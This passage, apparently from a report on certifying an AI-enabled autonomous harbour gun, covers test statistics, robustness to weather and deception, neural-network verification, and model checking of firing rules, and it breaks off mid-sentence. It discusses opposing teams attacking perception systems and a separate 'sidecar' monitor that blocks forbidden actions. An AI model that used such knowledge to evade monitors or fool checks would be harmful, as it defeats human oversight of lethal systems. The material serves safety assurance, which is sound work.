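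*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a robotic arm meant to grab space debris. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a physical testbed, where hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) present a method for expressing this kind of doubt in numbers. They use data from one environment to model a vision system's errors and calculate a worst-case probability that the system behaves safely. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. For the harbour, the result might be a 90 per cent chance that the model fits this port and, if it does, at least a 99 per cent chance that the system behaves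 safely. So far they have tried the method only on simple problems, such as a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Even so, it is a good way to present evidence about a weapon because the certifier can see how much the safety claim depends on the model.

Simulation is safer to rely on for finding failures than for counting successes. If the network misidentifies a simulated helicopter in haze, the testers can wait for a hazy evening and test it on a real one.

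### Lessons from self-driving cars

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks weapons developers should learn from self-driving cars. Militaries rarely publish their failures, but US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses such reports to sort California's 2023 crashes into four groups.

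In half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked hard, probably for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33 per cent involved a poor response to something unexpected that somebody else did. Missed detections caused 10 per cent and planning mistakes 7 per cent. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only these last two kinds of failure, so the other 83 per cent of crashes came from kinds that emerged on real roads.

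These numbers are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often a car brakes for nothing. Cummings calls the largest group "possible" false detections, since a driver can also run into the back of a car that stopped for a good reason. But only around 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are of this type, which makes her explanation plausible. Her main point, that a simulation contains only the situations somebody thought to put in it, would hold even if the shares were off by a fair amount.

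One of her cases is a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her, and then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A tester would have had to imagine this sequence before simulating it. Flaherty describes a less serious surprise at sea. An autonomous Royal Navy vessel stopped suddenly in empty water as a helicopter crossed its bow at 100 knots. The helicopter was broadcasting its position on a system that ships use, and the vessel's software apparently classified it as a very fast boat.

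A car brakes when it detects something that isn't there, whereas the harbour gun might fire. Cummings mentions shadows and low sun as possible causes of false detections, and both occur in a harbour every clear evening.

She thinks a ban on AI in weapons is impractical because the same technology has so many civilian uses. She wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and share them with other countries. She considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but much of her evidence concerns GPT-4 and other older models. The harbour's recognition network is also not generative.

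Her case for physical testing is convincing, but people plan what happens on a test range, so it is less likely to produce the kind of surprises that self-driving cars met in ordinary traffic. The harbour's developers could test in more realistic conditions by running the perception component in the real port with the gun disconnected and recording what the system would have fired at. With 20 protected aircraft passing each day, they would collect 2,995 encounters in about five months. Many of those would involve the same few aircraft on the same routes, so they would amount to fewer than 2,995 independent trials. The developers would also learn very little about how well the system detects attackers, since hardly any would appear.

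### What testing alone cannot show

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates required for the most critical functions in civil aviation. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

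Engineers could try to avoid this by combining several less reliable components, as in the taxiway example. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 hours are much easier to test than one that fails once in 100 million, and if their failures are independent, both should fail together only about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that demonstrating independence to that standard would take just as much testing. They could cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. EASA's guidance likewise tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

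Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by examining how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. They calculated that a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, if nothing else is known about it.

Usually, though, something else is known. The certifier may have seen the training data, the design and the record of a similar system, and this prior evidence can reduce the number of trials. Suppose it justifies 90 per cent confidence that the harbour system practically never mistakes a crewed aircraft for a target. In the other 10 per cent of cases, assume that it does so 1 time in 1,000. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the certifier has the worse system is

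$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999^n}{0.1 \times 0.999^n + 0.9}.$$

This falls to 5 per cent after 747 trials, a quarter of the 2,995 in the table. The saving comes entirely from the starting confidence. If the certifier starts at 50 per cent, the system needs 2,943 trials, and at 95 per cent it needs none. The calculation would therefore allow an optimistic certifier to approve a weapon without testing it. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical for this reason. Reaching 10⁻⁹ after a test of realistic length requires almost that much confidence before the test, and they doubted that anyone could justify it.

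A record from earlier versions of a system or from other places is especially easy to overrate. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), its guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, says results from particular tests are hard to generalise partly because models can be sensitive to small changes in the input and depend in complex ways on their training data, and because developers change the systems quickly. The department wants testers involved from early in development, which should at least help them judge how much the older evidence is worth.

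Arguments from a system's design are often stronger. The harbour's engineers could add a radio query that blocks the gun whenever an aircraft replies with a friendly code. If the camera mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 friendly aircraft for targets and the query misses fewer than 1 in 10 of them, the combined rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the two fail independently. Testers need 299 error-free trials for the camera and 29 for the query, 328 in total instead of 2,995. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each result separately, so confidence in the combined claim is somewhat lower.

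Independence is easier to defend here than it was for Knight and Leveson's programs, because low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on a radio. A second camera would be a much worse choice. Even with the radio, the engineers have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a power fault that affects both devices or a damaged aircraft that has lost its transponder and also looks unusual. The query would not help identify a gull or a paraglider, which carry no transponder.

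The harbour's limits are also far looser than 10⁻⁹. A good design argument and a few hundred well-chosen flights might be enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 per encounter in the conditions that matter most. But it's hard to see how anyone could gather the evidence for 1 in 10,000 in all 180 conditions. In that case, the authority can accept a weaker claim or remove conditions from the mission domain. Excluding dusk would leave 120 conditions and cut the trials needed for the 1-in-100 claim from 53,820 to 35,880.

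## Testing robustness to changed conditions and deception

The error rates from the harbour's tests apply only while conditions in the harbour resemble those in the test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. A system is robust if it still performs as required under such a shift, or when an enemy tries to make it fail.

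Nobody arranges natural changes such as haze, low sun, a new crane in the background, a different camera angle or years of salt on the lens, so testers can estimate how often each one occurs and how much it harms recognition. A kite shaped like an aeroplane is an unfamiliar object if the training data contained no kites. The network has no correct label for it, so testers check whether the system refrains from treating it as a target. In deception, an enemy chooses the conditions, so average performance across conditions is of little use to the certifier.

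Suppose an intruder can appear in 50 different ways, and the system always misses intruders who use one of them but never misses the rest. If intruders chose at random, the system would miss 2 per cent of them, well within the harbour's limit of 1 in 20. But an enemy who has discovered which way the system misses will use it every time, and the system will miss every intruder.

### Writing the requirement

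"The system shall be robust to weather" is impossible to test. A usable requirement states the set of changes, the permitted loss of performance, the confidence that the evidence must support, and what the system must do when recognition fails. For the harbour, the authority might write:

| | Natural change | Unfamiliar objects | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of changes | Haze, with visibility from 10 kilometres down to 3 | Flying objects of types absent from the training data | Whatever an opposing team can devise in ten days, with a stated budget and stated knowledge of the system |
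| Permitted loss | Misses may rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10; errors on crewed aircraft must stay below 1 in 1,000 | The system treats fewer than 1 in 10 such types as targets | The team gets at most 1 in 5 intruders past the system and never makes it fire at a protected aircraft |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, counting separate flights | 95 per cent, counting each type once | No percentage; the result covers this team, budget and version |
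| Response to failure | Lock the gun and alert the operator | Track and report without firing | Hold fire, alert the operator and keep the recording |

In haze, the authority may accept that the gun lets more intruders through, but it has no reason to accept more attacks on helicopters.

Specifying how a system should respond to changed conditions is difficult. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the problem, but somebody still has to decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. For a weapon, holding fire also carries risk. An enemy who cannot trick the harbour gun into shooting at the wrong aircraft may settle for making its identifications so uncertain that it holds fire and lets attackers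 through.

### The Air Force's target recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above, and was right about 25 per cent of the time.

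The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed in this case, although people often cite it as an example of a new angle ruining a recogniser. Simpson also gave no accuracy figure for the original sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown. To find the cause, testers would have to vary the three factors separately, which takes only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. It estimated its own success rate at 90 per cent and was, in his words, "confidently wrong". A confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of failure, because wrong answers may also pass it.

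A test on ten images would have exposed the problem. If the program had been right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of it getting three or fewer right would have been about 1 in 110,000. At 25 per cent accuracy, two or three is the typical result. The harbour's certifier could therefore require a test on a few dozen labelled images whenever someone replaces the camera or moves the mast. That is far too few to establish a low error rate, but enough to detect a drop in accuracy this large.

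Simpson blamed the training data. Cummings calls this kind of failure "brittleness" and attributes it to too many images from one type of sensor or viewpoint and too few from others. Defense One notes that militaries may have plenty of overhead pictures of an enemy's missiles but hardly any from other angles.

### New places and bad weather

Moving a system to another country can be enough to cause a shift. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a network trained to read German traffic signs. The network classified 96.5 per cent of the German test images correctly, but only 88.2 per cent of the Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of the Chinese signs, although its developers had removed every type of sign that the German collection lacked. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times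 its error rate on German signs.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) predicts that weapons will have the same trouble. It gives the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the developers adjust the weapon to do better in those trials, they may make it worse in the tropics, and the European trials would not reveal this. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it fits the traffic-sign figures. It is also a reason to be careful about using evidence from the desert airfield to approve the harbour system.

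Weather studies usually add artificial rain, fog or darkness to existing images in graded steps, so that testers can compare the same scene with and without it. *AegisBench* (2026) did this with three detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. It measured recall, the share of people that a detector finds. Rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11 per cent, while low light reduced it to zero. Averaging the two results would hide the complete failure in low light. The harbour's domain permits light rain and runs until 20 minutes after sunset, and on this evidence the authority should be much more concerned about low light than about rain.

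Even the 11 per cent fall, which is relative to recall in clear conditions, could double the number of people missed. A detector that found 90 people out of 100 in clear conditions would find 80 in such rain, so it would miss 20 instead of 10.

Studies of drone detection are closer to the harbour's problem. Many of them report mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or draws its boxes in the wrong place. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. This threshold is hard to meet for small objects. Suppose the true box is 20 pixels wide and 5 high, and the detector draws its box 2 pixels too low. The overlap is 60 pixels and the total area is 140, so the ratio is 0.43 and the detection counts as wrong.

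*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared several versions of one family of detectors on synthetic weather. Snow hurt detection most, followed by fog, rain, rain with fog, and leaves. Rain and fog together did less harm than either alone, perhaps because the simulated intensities differed, so testers shouldn't assume that a test in seemingly worse weather covers a combination they skipped. The order was the same for all versions, but under the strictest measure of box placement the size of the loss varied a lot between them, with standard deviations of 5.8 to 7.4 percentage points. A certifier could use another model's results to decide which weather to test first, but not to predict how much accuracy the harbour network will lose.

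The harbour's testers could copy the design of *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). It uses ten levels of fog and subtracts the mAP at each level from the mAP in clear air, which would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. It also repeats the tests with three different settings for the light that the fog scatters, to check that the conclusions do not depend on one choice in the simulation. It reports results separately for small, medium and large objects, and counts an object as small if the geometric mean of its width and height is under 50 pixels.

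Nearly all of the harbour's targets would be small by that definition. If each camera pixel covers 0.1 milliradians, a 3-metre wing at 1,500 metres is 20 pixels wide. If the aircraft looks a quarter as tall as it is wide, it reaches the 50-pixel limit only at 300 metres, the inner edge of the firing zone. An average over all sizes would therefore be a poor measure of performance on these targets.

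The choice of measure can also change which system looks best. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection*, a 2026 study, compared ways of altering training images to make a detector more robust.<br>

*Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* tested drone detectors on foggy images. The detector trained with the "Copy-Paste" method had the highest precision, with 80.9 per cent of its detections being real drones. But its mAP was only 44.5 per cent, because it reported the clearly visible drones and missed the obscured ones. The "MixUp" method had slightly lower precision, 79.2 per cent, and a much better mAP of 52.7 per cent. A requirement that covered only false alarms would have favoured the Copy-Paste detector, even though it missed more drones.

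### Objects that nobody trained it on

Many classifiers have to divide their confidence among the classes they know. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a kite gets raw scores of 6 for aircraft, 2 for bird and 1 for boat. Its confidence for aircraft is then

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.976,$$

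which is above the 0.95 that the harbour's original orders required. The figure means only that the kite resembles an aircraft more than it resembles a bird or a boat. The Royal Navy vessel that took a helicopter for a very fast boat may have made a similar mistake.

Testers can measure this by keeping some types of object out of the training data and flying them past the camera, such as a kite, a weather balloon, a hang-glider or a plastic bag in the wind. They should count types rather than flights, since 100 flights by one kite reveal little about balloons. If the system raised no false alarms on 29 types, the zero-error formula would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that it treats fewer than 1 in 10 unfamiliar types as targets.

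That claim assumes that the 29 types are a random sample of everything unfamiliar that might fly over the harbour. They can't be, because the test includes only types that somebody thought of. The test is still worth doing, because firing at a weather balloon is a failure even if the sample isn't representative. A separate monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during use can add some protection.

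### Testing against deception

A deception test needs an opposing team with clear limits on its time, money and knowledge. Knowledge matters most, because a team that has only watched the gun from a boat is a very different opponent from one with a copy of the network, which an enemy gets by capturing a system. The authority should therefore ask for results at more than one level of access.

The report should state how many times the team tried to get an intruder past the system or cause a false engagement, and how often each succeeded. It should also state how long the team needed, whether the effect lasted as range, angle and light changed, and whether the operator noticed. Testers have to make these measurements outdoors with the real sensors, because an effect on stored image files may disappear at 1,500 metres, and a system that resists every altered file may still fail in front of a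 physical object that nobody simulated.

If the team finds no successful attack, the system may be robust, or the team may have looked in the wrong place. For one set of problems in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers built small networks with violations that standard search methods have difficulty finding. The competition's winner found 45 of them, while a simple tool using a standard automated search found none. On another set, about classifying sentences, the same simple tool found all 662 known violations. A certifier who hears that "no attack succeeded" should ask which methods the team used and whether they would have found a weakness planted on purpose.

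DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on attacking and defending AI systems. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences for learned perception and released tools for evaluating them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that can assess military AI by attacking it. Such a team would be well suited to testing the harbour system, but its findings would apply only to the version it attacked and the methods it knew.

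Farrell and colleagues describe a case study from another DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, about an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Researchers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, as well as parts of the complete system. They had to allow for currents, poor communications and a partly known environment, but not for an enemy trying to mislead the vehicle.

### Proving that no violation exists

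Neural-network verification seeks to prove that a network will not fail on any input in a defined set, rather than searching for failures. A typical set contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one level in each colour value. There are far too many such images to test individually, so the verifier calculates limits on the network's output that hold for all of them.

Take a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

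$$y = 0.3 - \max(0,\,x_1-x_2) - \max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

and the requirement is that $y$ stays above zero. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each of the two maximum terms lies between 0 and 0.2. If both were 0.2, $y$ would be −0.1, and this rough calculation cannot rule out a violation. The verifier then splits the problem. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the last term is zero and $y$ is at least 0.1. If $x_1$ is smaller, the other term is zero and $y$ is again at least 0.1. Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the requirement holds for all of them.

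Real networks contain many thousands of such terms. Splitting just 30 of them can produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. The best tools calculate tighter limits so that they split fewer terms, and they process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding a violation in the other 1,182. It proved all 18 requirements for the largest network, which had 138 million parameters and took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Some of these requirements allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

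Judging by those numbers, network size is no longer the main obstacle, but the amount of change to the input still is. The traffic-sign networks had fewer than 2 million parameters. Their problems allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels, and no tool proved any of the 45 requirements. The winning tool found violations in 36. One of these was the network that had scored 96.5 per cent on ordinary German signs.

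The problem set closest to the harbour case used a simplified object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 requirements. Each required at least one of the detector's boxes to still find the original object after any permitted change. Such proofs would help show that the harbour system does not lose an intruder. They would not rule out an extra box around an aircraft that isn't there, so the certifier of a gun would need a separate requirement to cover false detections.

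Training a network for robustness makes its robustness easier to prove but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. When developers trained one design to classify small photographs into ten classes and withstand changes of up to 2 grey levels, it classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66 per cent. When they trained it to withstand changes of up to 8 grey levels, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An error rate of about 43 per cent on unaltered images is too high for a weapon, however well the network resists small changes.

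The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without valid evidence. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug, while the winner did so once. On small image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the results could not reveal a false proof because the designers had removed most cases with known violations. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, a weapons certifier should want at least two independently written verifiers to agree.

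Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a boundary can change with the details of the calculation. The harbour's engineers should therefore leave a margin, for example by proving that the score stays above 0.96 when the threshold is 0.95, and they should run the proof on the version of the network that goes into the weapon.

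### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks too large or complicated for a verifier. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot easily change which label is most common.

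Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. The label stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label is at least $p_A$, and the probability that it gets any particular other label is at most $p_B$. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 because 99 per cent of the area under the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values.

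With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is

$$R = 0.125 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 0.58.$$

Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the testers estimate it from samples. If all of 299 noisy copies get the same label, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. Testing that many copies of each image from a camera that produces 30 images a second would require almost 9,000 runs of the network every second.

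The radius is generous for some changes. It covers altering one colour value by 147 of the 255 grey levels. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and weather alters nearly all of them. If the sun comes out and every value brightens by a single grey level, the size of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{1}{255}\approx 1.52.$$

This is more than twice the radius, so the certificate does not cover the change, even though no human observer would notice it. The network may well handle it correctly, but the proof does not guarantee that.

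More noise would enlarge the radius. To reach 1.52 with the same probabilities, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.65, a standard deviation of 167 grey levels, and the network would have to recognise a distant aircraft in 99 per cent of copies with that much noise. The alternative is to keep $\sigma$ at 0.25 and show that the network assigns another label to fewer than about 6 in 10 billion noisy copies, which would mean testing about 5 billion copies of one image without an error.

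Each certificate also applies to only one image. At 1,500 metres, an aircraft flying sideways across the view at 25 metres a second moves by its own width of 20 pixels in 0.12 seconds. If it covers 100 pixels and its brightness differs from the sky's by 0.3, the image changes by about 7, or twelve times the radius, so a certificate for one frame does not cover a frame taken an eighth of a second later. If the original label was wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every image within the radius.

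### Why nobody can write down every realistic change

Both kinds of proof need an exact description of the permitted changes. "Each value may change by one grey level" is exact, but it includes speckled patterns that no camera would produce and leaves out the change in light when a cloud passes. Nobody has a formula for the ideal set, which would contain every image that the harbour camera might record of a given aircraft, in any permitted weather, from any angle and with any amount of wear, and no others.

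Engineers can use physics to model some changes in conditions, such as how haze scatters light or how the view changes as the camera turns. But salt can dry on a lens in too many patterns to model them all, and the system may encounter types of aircraft that do not exist yet. Leahy and colleagues argue that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about, and have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. Deception makes this problem worse, because the enemy looks for whatever the designers left out.

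The right answer can also change as the image changes. As haze thickens, even an expert will eventually be unable to tell the aircraft from a gull. Beyond that point, the system should report that it cannot tell, so a proof that it always answers "aircraft" would show that it behaves incorrectly. Somebody has to decide where that point lies, and experts will disagree.

### Proofs about meaningful changes

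Researchers partly address this problem by describing changes by their causes. Brightening an image, for example, alters 150,528 values, but a single number describes how much brighter the image becomes. A verifier can examine every brightness within a range, including the change that was outside the smoothing certificate.

Camera movement can also be described with only a few numbers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covered indoor scenes from a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 violations. Rather alarmingly, even such small movements could change the network's answer in those six cases. If wind turned the harbour's mast by 0.1 degrees, that would be 400 times the certified rotation.

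For changes without a simple formula, researchers train a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers. They attach it to the network under test and verify the two together, so the verifier searches over those numbers instead of all the pixels. One such model slants handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 of its verification problems, proving 64 and finding violations in 8. Another generates the view from an aircraft on a taxiway, given its position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The best tools settled all 60 of that model's problems, proving 59 and finding a violation in the other.

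A third model generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, but 12 of the answers were violations. A violation means that either the estimate is wrong or the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, and someone has to look at the picture to tell which.

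The harbour's engineers could train a generator on recordings of aircraft in haze and prove that the recogniser never mistakes a helicopter for a target in any image the generator can produce. This would be much better evidence than a certificate about grey levels. But the proof would cover only the generator's haze, so the testers would have to compare that with real haze, as with any simulator.

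## Verifying the decision component and the monitors that can stop it

The decision component is easier to verify than the recogniser because engineers can write out everything it is supposed to do. In the harbour, ten times a second, it reads a few values, such as what the camera and radar report and whether a ferry is moving, and chooses one of four actions. The table gives a first draft of its rules. The software checks the rows from top to bottom and takes the first action whose conditions hold.

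| Action | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Abort | The gun is engaging an aircraft, and the operator says stop, the aircraft sends a friendly reply or leaves the zone, a ferry gets under way, the link fails or permission lapses |
| Engage | Both sensors match the object to the target profile, it has sent no friendly reply, it is inside the zone, no ferry is under way, the link works and permission is in force; or the operator has approved the attack |
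| Ask | The two sensors disagree, the link works and permission is in force |
| Wait | Anything else |

A friendly reply is the coded answer to the radio query. Permission holds while the half-hour authorisation is current and the weather and light are within the mission domain's limits. The default is "wait", so the software has an instruction even in situations nobody foresaw. The draft contains a serious mistake that a reviewer could easily miss.

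### What the system must never do

Most military requirements are positive, meaning they state what a system shall do, such as detect 95 per cent of intruders. A negative requirement states what the system shall never do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a study for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that American defence acquisition has no structured way to write, track and test negative requirements for AI. They accept that safety analyses and policies often imply such limits, but programmes rarely record them as formal requirements, so nobody is clearly responsible for keeping them in force as the software changes.

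Fasano and Silva want each negative requirement to trace back to a particular hazard or legal limit. Their examples include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on engagement authority, and conditions for aborting when sensors degrade. A list for the harbour might begin like this:

| The gun must never | Hazard | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire while the barrel points at the ferry terminal | Stray shells | Test a switch on the gun mount that cuts the firing circuit |
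| Fire more than 30 minutes after activation | A gun that nobody is watching | Test a separate clock, including with faults |
| Fire at an aircraft that has sent a friendly reply | Loss of a friendly aircraft | Prove it from the decision rules |
| Fire at a crewed aircraft | Deaths | Estimate the error rate |

The last requirement is the most important, but nobody can guarantee it because the gun cannot directly measure whether someone is on board. Engineers have to replace it with a requirement they can test, such as a false engagement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

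Fasano and Silva propose enforcing the list with a "sidecar", a separate piece of software that checks every action the main software proposes and blocks the forbidden ones. A different contractor could build it, so that the people rewarded for mission performance do not also control the limits. This is a good idea, but if a separately built sidecar still relies on the same camera as the main software to recognise crewed aircraft, it will let the same mistakes through. It is much better suited to limits on position and time, which it can measure with its own receiver and clock. The study is about undersea vehicles, and the design is a concept that Fasano and Silva have not yet tried on a real vehicle.

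To test a negative requirement, testers try to cause the forbidden action, for example by freezing a sensor, cutting the link in the middle of an engagement or feeding the software a false position. If 2,995 attempts produce no violation, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers need a proof to establish that the system will never take the forbidden action.

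### Model checking the harbour rules

In model checking, a program compares a formal requirement with every possible execution of a system, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, explain. For the harbour, it would go as follows:

1. Engineers list the values that the software can hold. The sensors can both match the profile, disagree, or both find no match. The operator's last answer can be "approve", "stop" or nothing. Five other conditions are either true or false: a friendly reply, a position inside the zone, a moving ferry, a working link and permission. That makes 3 × 3 × 2⁵ = 288 combinations. Since any of the four actions may be in progress, there are 1,152 states.
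2. They describe how one state can follow another. Any of the values may change between two cycles, after which the rules determine the action. Each state therefore has 288 possible successors, and there are 331,776 possible steps.
3. They write the requirement in logic. "The gun never engages an aircraft that has sent a friendly reply" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{engage} \wedge \text{friendly reply}),$$

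where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and".

4. The checker starts from the state in which the operator switches the system on. It adds every state that the system can reach in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds no new ones.
5. If any of these states violates the requirement, the checker prints the steps that lead to it. This list of steps is a counterexample.

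An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, and it would find a counterexample in the draft rules. The camera and radar disagree about an aircraft, so the system asks the operator. The aircraft then sends a friendly reply, but the operator is looking at a picture a few seconds old and approves the attack. The second half of the "engage" row now applies, so the gun fires at an aircraft that has just identified itself as friendly. In the next cycle, the "abort" row stops the gun. But the approval still stands, so the gun fires again a tenth of a second later and keeps alternating between engaging and aborting.

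Engineers can fix this by letting the operator's approval replace only the agreement between the sensors, and making the software recheck all the other conditions before every shot. A more detailed model would still show a violation, because if the radio takes one cycle to pass a reply to the decision component, the gun may fire for a tenth of a second after the reply arrives. Rewriting the rules cannot remove that delay, so engineers have to change the requirement, perhaps to "the gun stops firing within 0.2 seconds of a friendly reply".

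Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish safety properties (bad things never happen) from liveness properties (good things eventually happen). The certifier needs both, because a gun that never fires would satisfy every negative requirement on the list. A liveness property for the harbour might be that if a target meets all the conditions for one second, the gun engages it before that second is over.

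Requirements can also contradict each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that one Singapore driving handbook advises a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while another forbids crossing a double white line. A badly parked car can make it impossible to follow both. In the harbour, one order might require the gun to engage any intruder within 500 metres of the fuel depot, while another forbids firing when a ferry is moving. A checker can find the situations in which both orders apply, but people have to decide which takes priority.

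The number of states grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. Each aircraft can be in 144 states, and the ferry, the link and the permission have 8 combinations that apply to all the aircraft. Ten aircraft therefore have 8 × 144¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²², joint states. Engineers can often avoid listing them by proving the requirement for a single aircraft and showing that the others cannot alter its record. That second step would fail if a fault could attach one aircraft's friendly reply to another aircraft's track.

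### Layers, and what a proof leaves out

Dividing the system into layers also keeps proofs manageable. Fisher and colleagues propose a framework with three layers, for reactions, rules and principles, and consider certification separately for each. In the harbour, the reactions layer is the motor control that keeps the barrel on the target, which engineers can verify with control theory and tests. The rules layer is the table of actions, which suits model checking. The principles layer deals with cases where the rules conflict or do not fit, and people handle it because of the limits on what the machine may interpret. The proof about the rules can then treat aiming as a single step, as long as somebody has shown that aiming takes no longer than the proof assumes.

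But every proof about the rules concerns what the software has recorded, and the record may be wrong. A rescue helicopter with a broken transponder sends no friendly reply, and if the camera and radar both match it to the target profile, the software will fire the gun under the corrected rules. It will then have attacked a protected aircraft without violating anything the checker proved. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that formal guarantees apply to the model of a system and not to the system itself. Leahy and colleagues add that it is unclear how to verify that an autonomous system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct.

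Model checking is still worth doing because it can remove a whole class of errors that testers might never find. The remaining risk depends mostly on how often the sensors are wrong at the same time.

### Errors that two sensors share

Suppose the camera and the radar each mistake 1 per cent of protected aircraft for targets, and the gun fires only if both identify a target. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same protected aircraft in 0.01 × 0.01 of encounters, or one in 10,000.

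Now suppose that 10 per cent of each sensor's errors have a cause that misleads both. A clock fault might attach both measurements to the wrong aircraft, for example. With an error rate of $p$ for each sensor and a share $\beta$ of errors with a common cause, the joint error rate is about

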